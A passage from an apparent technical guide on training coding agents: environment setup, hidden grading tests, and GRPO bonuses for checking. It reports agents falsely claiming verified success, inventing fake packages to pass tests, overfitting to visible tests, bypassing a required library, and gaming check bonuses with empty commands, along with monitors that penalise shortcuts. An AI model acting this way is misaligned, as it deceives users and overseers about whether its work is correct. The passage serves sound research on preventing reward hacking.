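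In one of Gao's repair runs, the agent reported a bug as fixed even though neither of the two requested test suites had run. The agent, a Devstral model, was fixing a Django function that runs commands, and its patch used a name without importing it. Django's test runner calls the same function while starting up, so it crashed before reaching either suite. When Gao restored the original function during startup only, the requested tests ran on the agent's code and failed.

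## Preparing environments in which the agent can run tests

A test can expose a mistake only if it runs. In Gao's Devstral example, the agent's patch crashed Django's test runner, but a missing package or an outdated compiler would have stopped the tests too. A project's environment is everything it needs to run, including its programming language, the packages it depends on (its dependencies), and any databases or data files.

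Suppose the grading tests run in a working environment, but the agent's copy of the project lacks a package the tests need. A rollout that tries to install the package may run out of steps and score 0, while one that edits the code and submits immediately will sometimes pass. Training on outcome reward then makes the agent more likely to submit without checking its work. If the grading environment is broken as well, every rollout scores 0 and the agent learns nothing from the task.

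*EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that a stable environment lets an agent learn from the code rather than from setup errors. The paper did not test this by training agents, so the harm from an unstable environment is predicted from how the reward works rather than measured.

### From the toolchain to the first test report

Setup has a natural order, because each stage depends on the ones before it:

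1. **Toolchain.** Install the versions of the language, compiler and build tools that the project requires, then print the versions to confirm them.
2. **Dependencies.** Install the packages, then import them with the same copy of the language that will run the tests.
3. **Services and data.** Start any database or server, and add the files and settings that the tests expect. Send each service a request, because a service can crash just after its start command succeeds.
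4. **Test discovery.** Ask the test runner which tests it can find. For Python's pytest, `pytest --collect-only` lists them without running them.
5. **First complete test report.** Run the tests until the runner prints a final count of passes and failures.

*HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a setup agent that works in similar stages. The agent runs a check after each stage and, if the check passes, saves a snapshot of the container (the isolated system in which the project runs).

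The snapshots help because setup mistakes often show up late. While setting up DataHub, one agent installed version 17 of Node, which runs JavaScript, without any error. That version no longer supported an old hashing method that the project's web interface needed, but the failure appeared only seven commands later, so retrying the last command would not have helped. In such cases, HerAgent returns to the snapshot from before the Node installation, corrects the version and repeats the later stages. When Li and colleagues divided the setup commands into eight arbitrary chunks instead of functional stages, success on 54 repositories fell from 90.7% to 48.1%.

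They also classified 904 failed setup records by cause, after removing those due to outside problems such as network outages.

| Cause | Share of failures (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete dependencies | 45.6 | pandas would not build because `mesonpy` was missing |
| Dependency conflict | 17.5 | A project had conflicting requirements for the Flask package |
| Faulty setup script | 12.5 | The agent generated Python code with a syntax error |
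| Wrong test command or scope | 12.5 | pytest tried to run an unfilled code template |
| Missing system tool or library | 6.3 | A sound package installed, but the PortAudio library it uses was absent |
| Wrong language or tool version | 4.6 | Deno needed a newer version of Rust's build tool |
| Incomplete test setup | 1.0 | Tests for distributed computing started without a required setting |

The two dependency categories account for 63% of failures. The boundaries between categories are somewhat uncertain, since the two researchers who assigned the labels initially agreed on only 70% of cases. By contrast, toolchain and runtime problems caused 60% of EnvPilot's failures, though there were only 25. In one, the agent installed a package manager but never added it to PATH, so later commands could not find it.

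### Telling failed tests from tests that never ran

An agent that sees an error after a test command needs to know whether any test ran. These three results mean different things:

```
5 passed, 2 failed                             # the tests ran
ModuleNotFoundError: No module named 'numpy'   # a package is missing
collected 0 items                              # the runner found no tests
```

Only the first result is a complete test report. The two failures may be bugs in the project, which is normal when the task is to fix one. In EnvPilot, Chen and colleagues therefore accept an environment with failing assertions as long as the runner starts, executes the tests and prints a final summary. They reject it if a package is missing, the code does not compile, the runner crashes or the agent never starts the tests. A language model applied this rule to 460 setup attempts and agreed with human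 experts on 98% of them.

Other standards are looser or stricter. Li and colleagues describe one benchmark that accepts an environment if pytest can list the tests, and another that requires at least one test to pass. A third requires the expected numbers of passed, failed and skipped tests. Checking these counts can catch problems that EnvPilot's rule would miss, such as a package that imports correctly but makes some assertions fail because it is the wrong version.

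A developer should run the tests on the original code before giving the task to an agent. If the test runner works on the original code but crashes after the agent's edit, the edit is the likely cause. Without that earlier run, the agent could mistake its own bug for a setup problem and dismiss it.

A working container must also be reproducible. Agents often repair an environment by hand and leave some of the commands out of the saved setup script. When Li and colleagues stopped HerAgent from writing successful repairs back to its script, only 25.9% of its setups worked in a fresh container, compared with 90.7% normally.

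Even the full system was inconsistent. It set up 25 of the 54 repositories on all three attempts, 24 on one or two attempts, and 5 on none. For training, it is therefore better to build an environment once, save it and start every rollout from the same copy. Otherwise, a rollout may score well because its setup happened to work, and GRPO will reinforce everything the agent wrote in it.

These results, together with SWE-bench's method of running tests before and after the reference fix, suggest five acceptance criteria:

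- The saved environment starts in a fresh container with the same permissions and network access that the agent will have.
- On the original code, the tests finish with the expected numbers of passes, failures and skips, and repeated runs agree.
- The fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code because of the reported bug and pass with the reference fix. The developer then removes these tests from the agent's copy.
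- A deliberate error in the project's source makes a relevant test fail. This confirms that the tests run the files the agent will edit, not another installed copy.
- Every required package comes from its real source and is not a stand-in written to make the tests pass.

### Installed environments that do not work

Setup tools often use signals that are easier to obtain than a complete test report. In *SETUPX*, Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of checking imports in 100 Python repositories that an existing tool had set up. In the first, pyright read the code without running it and reported imports it could not find, and 90% of the repositories passed. In the second, an agent tried to import the dependencies inside the container, and only 38% passed.

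Pyright can find a package's files on disk, but it does not run them. A package can be installed and still fail on import, as the sound package in Li and colleagues' study did. For three specialised setup tools, Zhou and colleagues found success rates 23 to 52 percentage points lower than the tools reported. They used language models that ran commands in the container to judge success, so the size of these gaps is less certain than their direction.

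Machine-learning research code is especially likely to be installed but not usable, because it often needs a graphics processor (GPU) and compiled components that match it. *ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had four agents, running on models from late 2025, set up 44 such repositories, then ran a series of hidden checks.

| Check | Repositories that passed, range across agents (%) |
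|---|---|
| The project's program runs on an ordinary processor | 51.7–58.6 |
| The software can see a GPU | 79.5–93.2 |
| The project's program runs on one GPU | 41.9–48.8 |
| The project's program runs on several GPUs | 34.4–37.5 |

The percentages leave out repositories where a check did not apply. For the agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the GPU was visible in 41 of 44 environments, but the program ran on it in only 18 of 43. If the GPU was visible in all 18, it was also visible in 22 or 23 of the 25 that failed. That gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, so seeing the GPU was weak evidence that the program would run on it.

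For one repository, two agents each produced an environment of more than 11 gigabytes in which the package `mmcv` imported normally but lacked a compiled part that the training program needed. Importing `mmcv.ops`, as the training program does, would have exposed the problem.

The agents also had to report which capabilities worked. Three of them made 16 to 20 false claims each, mostly about capabilities they had not tested. The fourth, which used GPT-5.1-Codex, made only four, and it often entered `null` where it was uncertain, which avoided giving the user false information. Its success rates were similar to the others', except that it made the GPU visible less often.

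### Checks on the wrong target

Even an agent that runs real code may run the wrong part of it. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could set up 51 published research projects on new virtual machines. A hidden verifier then ran a short version of an experiment from each paper. The models passed between 7.8% and 51.0% of the tasks.

In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent chose to stop before it reached a limit. In 86 of these, it had run a meaningful check, such as a training command or the project's main program, but on a target that was different from the verifier's or less demanding. In the other 16, it had only tried something like an import, a help command or a toy example.

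One task was to set up AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a test with a small artificial model, saw it pass and reported success. The paper's experiment used the repository's `run_glue.py` script, which failed because the `huggingface_hub` package was missing. The agent could have found the missing package by running that script for a few training steps.

The agent reported success in 60 of the 102 failed runs and only partial success in 32. One model, for example, could not finish building an old storage system and said so. Reports of partial success were a reliable warning, since only one of the 33 runs that ended with one passed the verifier.

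### Invented dependencies

When a required package is unavailable, an agent can make the tests pass by writing a fake one. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) used small projects that needed a package the agents could not legitimately obtain, for example because it was on a private company server. Any run that ended with passing tests therefore involved a fake package or altered tests.

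SetupX usually faked the package. When Matter added a rule against this to its prompt, the agent still faked the package in 15 of 24 runs, compared with all 16 runs without the rule. One agent recalled the rule but created the package anyway, writing, "This is the expected environment setup, not a test workaround."

Matter then built a simpler agent and tested other instructions and tools, with 16 runs per model in each condition.

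| Instructions and tools | Qwen3.5-Plus runs that cheated | GPT-5.6 Luna runs that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| No added instructions | 16 | 16 |
| Tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| General policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| General policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy that also forbids fake packages, and reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Direct instruction to stop and report a missing package | 3 | 0 |
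| Direct instruction and reporting tool, with the run ending after a report | 0 | 0 |

Most runs stopped cheating only when the instructions both named the forbidden behaviour and told the agent to report the problem. With the direct instruction alone, Qwen cheated in 3 of 16 runs, but the other 13 continued until they reached the step limit. When a report ended the run, Qwen reported that setup had failed in 15 of 16 runs. The samples are too small to rank the last three conditions.

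The surrounding prompt also mattered. Repo2Run, another setup agent, reminds the model at every step to make the tests pass. Even with the direct instruction and a proper reporting tool, it faked the package in 13 of 16 runs. After Matter replaced the prompt and removed the reminder, it never faked the package. A training scaffold that keeps telling the agent to make the tests pass may therefore encourage the same behaviour.

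Matter found no sign that a reporting option made agents give up on solvable tasks. When a similar project had an available dependency, the agents set it up in every graded run and never reported it as impossible. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger experiment on faulty tests, in which eight models were given a reporting tool and a policy against cheating. The share of tasks solved stayed about the same (50.6% before and 52.5% after), while cheating fell from 23.6% to 5.3% of runs. Neither experiment trained the models.

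### What to do when setup fails

Suppose an agent is fixing Django's `flush` bug, and the developer has configured Django's tests to use PostgreSQL. The database driver will not install, so the test runner cannot start. The agent has four options.

| Option | What it establishes | How a reward should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the environment and run the tests | Whatever those tests can show | The usual outcome reward, with nothing extra for the repair |
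| Run a narrower check | That the behaviour it exercises works | Accept it as evidence for that behaviour only |
| Read the code or check its syntax | That the code is valid and looks right | Do not accept it as evidence that the code works |
| Report the work as unverified | Nothing about correctness, but the user knows what remains untested | No penalty if the report is accurate |

Installing the real driver is the best choice if the agent can do it in reasonable time. If not, the agent can still run the counting script for this bug, which needs no database. That script meaningfully tests the `flush` fix, but not whether the change broke other commands. The agent could also run a narrower check with a temporary stand-in for the driver, provided it discloses the stand-in and removes it afterwards.

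These options can be combined. A good final report separates what the agent ran from what it could not run, and gives the user a way to finish the check:

```
Changed: OutputWrapper.flush() now flushes the underlying output.
Passed: the reproduction script, which failed before the change.
Not run: Django's test suite. The PostgreSQL driver did not install
    (error: pg_config executable not found).
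Unknown: whether the change affects other commands.
Next step: install the driver and run python tests/runtests.py.
```

In training, a developer can keep the outcome reward for correct work and add a small adjustment for the report. An agent that claims verified success gains b if the hidden tests pass and loses c if they fail. Reporting the work as unverified changes nothing. If p is the probability that the work is correct, claiming success pays on average only when

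p × b > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (b + c)

With b = 0.1 and c = 0.4, the threshold is 80%. An agent whose patches are right half the time does better to report its work as unverified if it has no check. Passing a substantive check with a likelihood ratio of 5 would raise the probability that a patch is right to about 83%, just above the threshold, but passing a perfunctory check would not raise it enough.

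This scheme is weak on easy tasks, where an agent may exceed the threshold without checking anything. The developer should therefore also check the log for each test run the agent mentions, and treat any invented run as a false claim.

Developers can deliberately make a dependency unavailable in some training tasks, and should then reward the agent for accurately reporting that setup is impossible. According to Gomez, OpenAI has proposed a similar approach, rewarding agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. Developers should mix these tasks with similar solvable ones, and give no reward for this report on the solvable ones, or the agent may learn to give up whenever an installation fails.

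If a network outage or a full disk stops a rollout, the developer should exclude that rollout from training, since its score would not reflect the agent's choices. The developer should identify these failures from the scaffold's records rather than the agent's account. Otherwise, the agent could avoid a low score by blaming the environment or breaking it.

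## Keeping the grading tests hidden during training

Once a project's tests run, the developer has to decide which of them the agent may run. Suppose Django's own test for the `flush` bug decides the reward and the agent can run it. The quickest way to earn the reward is to edit the code until that test passes, without rereading the bug report or writing a script that counts flushes. If the agent can't run the test, it has only the bug report and the code to go on, so it has to work out what a failure would look like and check for that.

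An agent that never sees the grading tests can't keep adjusting its code to fit them. This matters because, as *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) explains, a finite set of tests accepts many more programs than the specification does, and an agent that can stop as soon as the tests pass has no reason to check whether its program also meets the specification. Hiding a test does not make it stricter, though, so the faulty Qwen patch, which flushes on every `write`, would still earn the reward.

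### How much to show

| What the agent can use | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| All grading tests | Fast, precise feedback and higher scores | Passing the tests replaces the request as the goal |
| Some grading tests | Feedback on part of the task | The work is right only where the visible tests look |
| A limited number of verdicts | The agent must decide when its own evidence is good enough to submit | It can spend the verdicts on guesses |
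| Nothing | Checks have to come from the request | Lower scores, and no warning if a test is unfair |

*Zero2Repo* (2026) copies the finished work into a fresh container, adds the hidden tests there and never shows the agent the tests or their results. *GameAtlas* (2026) allows up to five submissions on most tasks, and the agent can check its work locally as much as it wants between them. Even with only five verdicts, the agent can rely on them instead of checking its own work. If a vague request has five plausible readings, for example, it can submit one version for each. Sion and April suggest returning a counterexample that includes the input, the observed behaviour and the guarantee it violates, but not the test code.

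Agents perform worse when the tests are hidden. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), where agents build whole projects from a description, showing Claude Sonnet 4.5 all the tests raised its pass rate from 40.2% to 59.4%. Test feedback also helped during training in *RLEF* (2024), where a small Llama model solved 17.2% of validation problems after training with feedback from public tests, but 12.2% after training without it. Visible tests help partly because they contain information that the request left out. On BOBA-Bench, showing agents the tests from earlier requests raised scores by 4–5 points, which Cuadron and Gupta attribute to the tests helping prevent regressions and revealing names and conventions.

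In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the task description, so that agents could pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but lowered scores on ordinary tasks. Making the tests readable but not editable restored those scores and stopped agents from changing the tests, but not from writing code that treated the tested cases specially. Allowing repeated submissions with feedback raised the pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

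### The evaluation gap

A developer who keeps some tests visible and others hidden can measure how far the visible ones overstate the quality of the work:

evaluation gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

Sion and April count a program as passing only if it passes every test in a set. If 90 of 100 programs pass all the visible tests and 60 pass all the hidden ones, the gap is 30 percentage points. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, instead calculate the gap for a single program from the share of tests it passes. Here are two programs that an agent produced while trying to build a C compiler:

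| Program | Visible tests passed (%) | Hidden tests passed (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers to the visible tests | 97 | 0 | 97 |
| Real but incomplete compiler | 53 | 43 | 10 |

The search software around the agent kept the program with the stored answers because it scored higher on the visible tests. Reinforcement learning that used those tests for the reward would also favor the wrong program. If these two programs formed a GRPO group and the reward were the share of visible tests passed, the program with the stored answers would get an advantage of +1 and the real compiler would get −1. Using the hidden tests for the reward would reverse the signs.

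SpecBench contains 30 tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests exercise one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine those features without adding requirements. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden test scores was larger for weaker models and for larger programs. The 90th percentile of this gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

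Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap", but most of it did not come from deliberate exploits. A typical database program handled joining, grouping and filtering correctly in isolation but failed when one query needed all three. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests while failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. Both deliberate exploits and ordinary bugs matter for training, because a reward based on the visible tests would give full marks to either.

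Showing more tests did not reliably narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 to 9 points, but the gap on the C compiler grew by 25 points.

Sion and April found no gap on three small services, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked from precise specifications and passed every hidden test in all 15 runs. In a pilot on short functions, they measured a 10-point gap on one benchmark, but it came from a single task whose hidden tests required a particular result for negative inputs that the description never mentioned. A gap is therefore evidence about the agent only if the hidden tests require nothing beyond the request.

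### Passing the tests without delivering the work

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) compared hidden and runnable grading tests on the same task. GitHub's Copilot agent, using either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, had to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library for Angular, a web framework. There were 222 grading tests, all run in a browser. In 6 of the 18 runs, the agent had no access to them. In the other 12, it could run them and see each test's name and result, but not its code.

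Without access to the tests, the agents passed 148–189 of them. With access, 11 of 12 runs passed 221 or 222. The agent in the other run never ran the tests and passed 161. But browser tests need an application to open, so they ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In 7 of the 12 runs, the agent had written at least one major feature directly into the page, and the library's version was unused or missing. One agent delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library and reported that sorting, selection and resizing were implemented.

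To confirm that a library feature was unused, Ma and colleagues replaced its code with code that did nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a Claude run where the page did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

The task description asked for reusable parts instead of a demonstration, and half of the prompts that gave access to the tests described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". GPT-5.5 still bypassed the library in both runs where it had that prompt and used the tests. The experiment covered one task with three runs per combination and involved no training. Training would probably make the problem worse, because the runs that bypassed the library would have earned the same reward as those that built it properly.

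### Shortcuts that remain when the tests are hidden

Agents can also fit their work to whatever tests they find in the repository. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team examined its own model's training rollouts and found that 30% overfitted to visible tests. These rollouts resolved 51.62% of their tasks, compared with 59.99% for all rollouts, which implies about 63.6% for the other 70%. Harder tasks may explain some of the difference, since an agent that is stuck has more reason to work backwards from a test. About half of the overfitted rollouts still earned the full reward, so outcome reward alone would not necessarily eliminate the behaviour.

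Retrieving an existing solution was more successful. It occurred in only 4.32% of rollouts, but 72.34% of those passed. Hiding the tests doesn't prevent this, because the answer itself leaks. The team had already removed later project history and cut network access for tasks that didn't need it.

It then added a monitor to the training. The monitor examines each rollout's commands, network access, opened files and final patch, and penalises the parts that match a list of known shortcuts. After each training interval, a reviewing agent reads a sample of new rollouts, especially those that passed or triggered the monitor, and adds any new shortcuts to the list.

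| Average over three SWE-bench variants (%) | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected | 40.22 | 60.53 |
| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.57 | 0.56 |
| All passes | 68.79 | 61.09 |

The total pass rate fell by almost 8 points. A developer who looked only at that number would have concluded that the monitor had made the model worse. However, the measurement has a weakness, because the monitor that supplied the penalty also determined which passes were clean, so any shortcut it missed counts as a clean pass.

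Developers can also look for leaks before training starts. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi had a separate agent search the prepared environments for ways to cheat, closed the ones the agent found, and repeated the search until it found none. During training, a grader set the reward to zero for rollouts with confirmed cheating, which stayed below 2% of all rollouts.

### Hidden tests that reject correct work

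The main objection to hidden tests is that they may be wrong, and the agent has no way to find out. It can read the request correctly, write a sound fix, confirm it with a substantive check and still score 0 because a test required something nobody asked for. Training then discourages both the fix and the check.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, measured how often this happens in SWE-Gym, a widely used collection of training tasks from GitHub. SWE-Gym accepts tasks by the same before-and-after test as SWE-bench, which shows that one solution can earn the reward, but not that other correct solutions can. The audit works as follows:

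1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol compare every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests with the issue, and flag any that might reject a correct fix.
2. For each flagged assertion, a coding agent from each model family writes an alternative fix that follows the issue but differs from the reference fix in the flagged detail.
3. The agent runs the tests on that alternative. The task counts as flawed only if the tests reject it and the model considers it a reasonable reading of the issue. In most disputed cases, the two families review each other's alternatives and debate them.
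4. Where possible, the models add the missing requirement to the issue without revealing the solution, and the task goes through the audit again. Tasks that cannot be repaired this way drop out.

Of the 2,001 tasks whose assertions the models judged, 55% had a test that rejected a correct fix. About half of these required behaviour that wasn't requested in the issue. Others required an exact message or an interface that wasn't specified there. Two of the researchers checked 45 flagged assertions without seeing the models' verdicts. For 33 of them, both agreed that the required detail couldn't be determined from the issue or the repository. Adding one sentence to one issue raised the number of successful attempts from zero to seven out of eight.

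Repair usually failed. Only 184 of 588 attempts produced a task that passed the second audit, and 1,087 tasks remained in the final collection.

Wrong patches that passed the tests were also common. Zhang and colleagues counted a patch as wrong only if they could run a script that gave the same output on the original code and the reference fix but a different output on the patch. By this rule, 26.1% of passing patches were wrong. The models could not agree that another 37.3% were correct.

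#### Why a pass-rate filter misses the harmful errors

Tests that reject correct fixes do damage mainly in tasks the model sometimes solves. In the training sample, 20% of these tasks had such a test, and those flawed tasks supplied 19.5% of the groups from which the model could learn. Such tests were more common among tasks the model never solved, at 74%, but they do little harm there because GRPO provides no training signal from a group in which every rollout scores 0. Dropping never-solved tasks, as many developers do, therefore does little to prevent the damage.

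In one of them, the issue was a request for pandas, a Python data library, to warn users about an outdated kind of input. The issue didn't specify the wording, but the hidden test required the exact sentence that the developers later used. All eight rollouts added a warning. Two happened to reproduce the sentence and passed, and four others failed only because of the wording, so the reward trained the model to guess the sentence.

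Zhang and colleagues then trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on different sets of 512 tasks, three times per set.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (%) | SWE-bench Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original tasks | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original tasks, never-solved ones replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited tasks with tests against wrong patches | 62.6 | 57.3 |

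Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher than training on the original ones, while dropping never-solved tasks brought no consistent gain. Scores from individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Adding tests to catch wrong patches made no detectable difference, but those tests caught only a quarter of the wrong patches. The benchmarks also can't show whether the model now writes fewer wrong patches, because their own tests accept some of them.

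Benchmarks have the same problem as training sets. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that, in an audit of tasks that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken in SWE-bench Pro, the recommended replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

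#### Cheaper audits

The Qwen Team uses a single judging agent that explores the repository and checks whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. The second check is harder. When the judge had examples and the reference fix, human annotators had also approved 76% of the tasks it approved on that check, and it approved 87% of the tasks they had approved. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two benchmarks and left them about the same on a third.

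*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the audit part of building each task. An agent removes a working feature from a project, describes the feature's behaviour and writes tests for it, then looks for assertions that the description doesn't support, such as exact wording or an incidental order. A reviewer then compares four attempted solutions with the test verdicts and rejects the task if a correct attempt failed or a wrong one passed. Training on 5,545 tasks that passed this and other filters beat training on about 8,000 unfiltered ones by 4.6 points on DeepSWE, a benchmark of software repairs, but by only 0.6 points on SWE-bench Pro. The filters also removed leaked solutions and unstable tests, so fairer tests alone don't explain the gain.

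### Whether hidden tests lead to better checks

Hiding tests removes a reason not to check. Whether agents then write good checks is a separate question, and the evidence is thin.

Building to the Test has the most direct comparison. Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files in each run without access to the grading tests, and none in the six runs with access. But its tests exercised the code in small pieces and never used the table in a browser as a person would, although errors were most likely there, so they missed 33–57 of the 222 behaviours. In one run the agent considered a browser test and decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic". BOBA-Bench also hides its grading tests, and there a passing local run was very weak evidence that the work was correct.

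CodeMidas tracked agents during training while keeping the grading tests outside their environment. The average number of different checks the agents ran after their last edit rose from 2.03 to 2.53. Among rollouts on the same task at the same stage of training, those in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks had a pass rate 4.2 percentage points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.8 to 6.6). These results are encouraging, but Ye and colleagues did not train a comparison model with visible tests, so the increase in checks may have come from reinforcement learning in general. They also counted different commands without testing whether those commands could have exposed a fault.

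Hidden tests may also encourage hedging, because an agent that doesn't know which behaviour a test will check can try to satisfy several possibilities at once. Without a grader for code quality, the models behind MiMo-V2.6 increasingly added speculative compatibility code, relaxed input checks and suppressed errors as they were trained to pass more tests. With the grader, they wrote smaller patches that stayed closer to the request.

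Sion and April's results suggest that an agent's view of the task limits its tests even when its code is right. They planted 46 faults in their three services. Tests by the agent that had built the software caught 85.1% of them on average, compared with 95.4% for tests by a fresh copy of the same model. For example, the builder had correctly tied payment retries to a user instead of a login session but never tested this, so its tests missed a planted fault that reversed it. The comparison somewhat favours the fresh copy, because it also received mutants that its first tests had missed and could add tests for them.

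None of these studies ran the direct experiment, which would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, let only one of them run the grading tests, and then measure how often each copy's own checks pass on wrong work in new tasks. Hiding the grading tests is still the sensible default, since an agent that can run them can easily do so instead of devising its own checks. To favour good checks directly, a developer has to reward them, for instance by scoring the agent's own tests.

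## Rewarding the act of checking and how agents game it

The simplest way to reward checking is to add a small bonus to the outcome reward whenever the agent runs a test after its last edit. With a bonus of 0.2, a rollout that passes the hidden tests scores 1.2 if the agent ran a test and 1 if it didn't, while a rollout that fails scores 0.2 or 0. The bonus is easy to compute because the scaffold can find test commands in the log. However, GRPO can enlarge this small bonus until it counts as much as correct work, and the agent can earn it with checks that could not have exposed a mistake.

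### How GRPO enlarges a small bonus

Suppose four rollouts of a hard task all fail, and the agent ran a test after its last edit in two of them. The rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.1, and each reward is 0.1 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.1:

(0.2 − 0.1) / 0.1 = +1

(0 − 0.1) / 0.1 = −1

The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A group with two passes, two failures and no bonuses would have rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the same advantages. GRPO therefore reinforces running a test in the first group as strongly as it reinforces correct work in the second. Cutting the bonus to 0.02 leaves the advantages unchanged, because the rewards' differences from the mean and their standard deviation shrink by the same factor.

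Without the bonus, the model would have learned nothing from four failures. The design is appealing because it lets the model learn from such a group, but the model learns only what the bonus rewards.

If all four rollouts pass but only two run a test, the rewards are 1.2, 1.2, 1 and 1, and the two correct rollouts without a test get an advantage of −1. The testing bonus keeps its intended weight only when some rollouts pass and others fail. If two pass, two fail, and one of each pair runs a test, the rewards are 1.2, 1, 0.2 and 0. Passing then raises the advantage by 1.96 and testing raises it by 0.39, which is the intended ratio of five to one.

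Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the general result for groups in which every rollout has the same outcome. If b is the bonus before scaling and λ is the coefficient that scales it, then

advantage = (b − group mean of b) / (standard deviation of b + ε/λ)

The constant ε, set to 0.000001 in their software, prevents division by zero. Unless λ is almost as small, ε/λ is negligible and the coefficient drops out.

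In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on household tasks in a text game, with a small extra reward for getting better at predicting what it would observe next. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on that reward, the models learned to predict their observations perfectly but ended with success rates of 0–1%, compared with 49.5% for a model trained without it. When Wang stopped dividing by the standard deviation, success rose to 51.6%. The same change without any prediction reward gave 52.6%, so the prediction reward no longer hurt performance, but it didn't improve it.

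Running a test is a more sensible habit than seeking out predictable situations, so a checking bonus might do less damage. But the same arithmetic applies to any bonus, and its effect can be worse when individual steps are rewarded. Wang's software normalised across all the steps in a group, up to 200, instead of across four rollouts. A single unusual value can get an advantage of about 14 among 200 values, compared with 1.5 among four. A final test is one step in a long run, so this normalisation could enlarge a bonus attached to that step alone.

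### Keeping the bonus in proportion

Several changes to the calculation prevent the enlargement when every rollout in a group fails. The table shows their effect on the two groups of four above.

| Calculation | All fail, two tested | Two pass, two fail, no bonus |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | ±1 | ±1 |
| Subtract the group mean, don't divide | ±0.1 | ±0.5 |
| Subtract the mean of the other rollouts, don't divide | ±0.13 | ±0.67 |
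| Normalise the bonus separately, then multiply by 0.2 | ±0.2 | ±1 |
| Pay the bonus only for passing work | 0 | ±1 |

*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) normalises step rewards separately across the group, then multiplies them by a coefficient and adds them to the outcome advantage. Scaling after normalisation preserves the coefficient's effect.

*LexiHorizon* (2026), which trains search agents, ties the bonus to the quality of the answer. The bonus grows with the number of tool calls up to 30, but a wrong answer earns none of it. This removes the incentive to make unnecessary calls on a failed task, but it also removes any chance of learning from that task. The bonus is still a problem when every answer in a group is fully correct, because GRPO would then compare the rollouts only by how many calls they made.

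A bonus of the right size can still lower performance. When Wang normalised the prediction reward separately and capped it, the model reached only 31.2%, compared with a baseline of 49.5%. Dropping groups in which every rollout failed gave 39.6%. Most of these results come from one training run each, but no version of the reward clearly beat training without it.

### Rituals that earn the bonus

Even with a different calculation, a rule that only detects test commands rewards substantive and perfunctory checks equally. After editing Django's `OutputWrapper`, an agent could satisfy a loose rule by running the unrelated template tests or a command that only imports Django. The counting script for the flush bug earns the same 0.2, but it takes longer to write and may fail, which creates more work, so the perfunctory check is the easier way to earn the bonus. The rule can even favour a careless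 agent over a careful one. If the counting script fails and the agent repairs its patch but then runs out of steps, it gets no bonus because its last action was an edit, while an agent that saw the same failure and submitted anyway gets 0.2.

Models have found similar shortcuts in training. *CodeDance* (2025) trained a model to answer questions about images by writing code. A reward for every successful tool call led the model to produce code containing only comments, which ran without errors and did nothing. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) rewarded coding agents for completing stages of the work but did not penalise empty steps. The agents learned to run `echo` and to repeat read-only or placeholder commands.

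Discouraging tool calls can lead a model to make too few. In *S1-VL* (2026), the first version of a tool reward gave full marks to a run with no tool calls, and the model stopped using tools altogether. The revised reward gives nothing for no calls, full marks for one call and less for each additional call. This worked for questions about images, but it would penalize a coding agent for rerunning a test after repairing its patch, which the agent has good reason to do.

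Rewarding an action can also make an agent do it more often without improving its work. *Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent that could either click through an interface or call text-based tools. A bonus for tool calls raised their use in spreadsheets from 0.03 to 0.33, but accuracy on held-out tasks did not improve. The bonus was added after GRPO's normalisation, so that step did not enlarge it and does not explain the result.

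### Rewarding completed stages and penalising empty commands

Lean4AgenticRL tries to pay for what a stage of work achieved instead of for the commands in it. Training works as follows:

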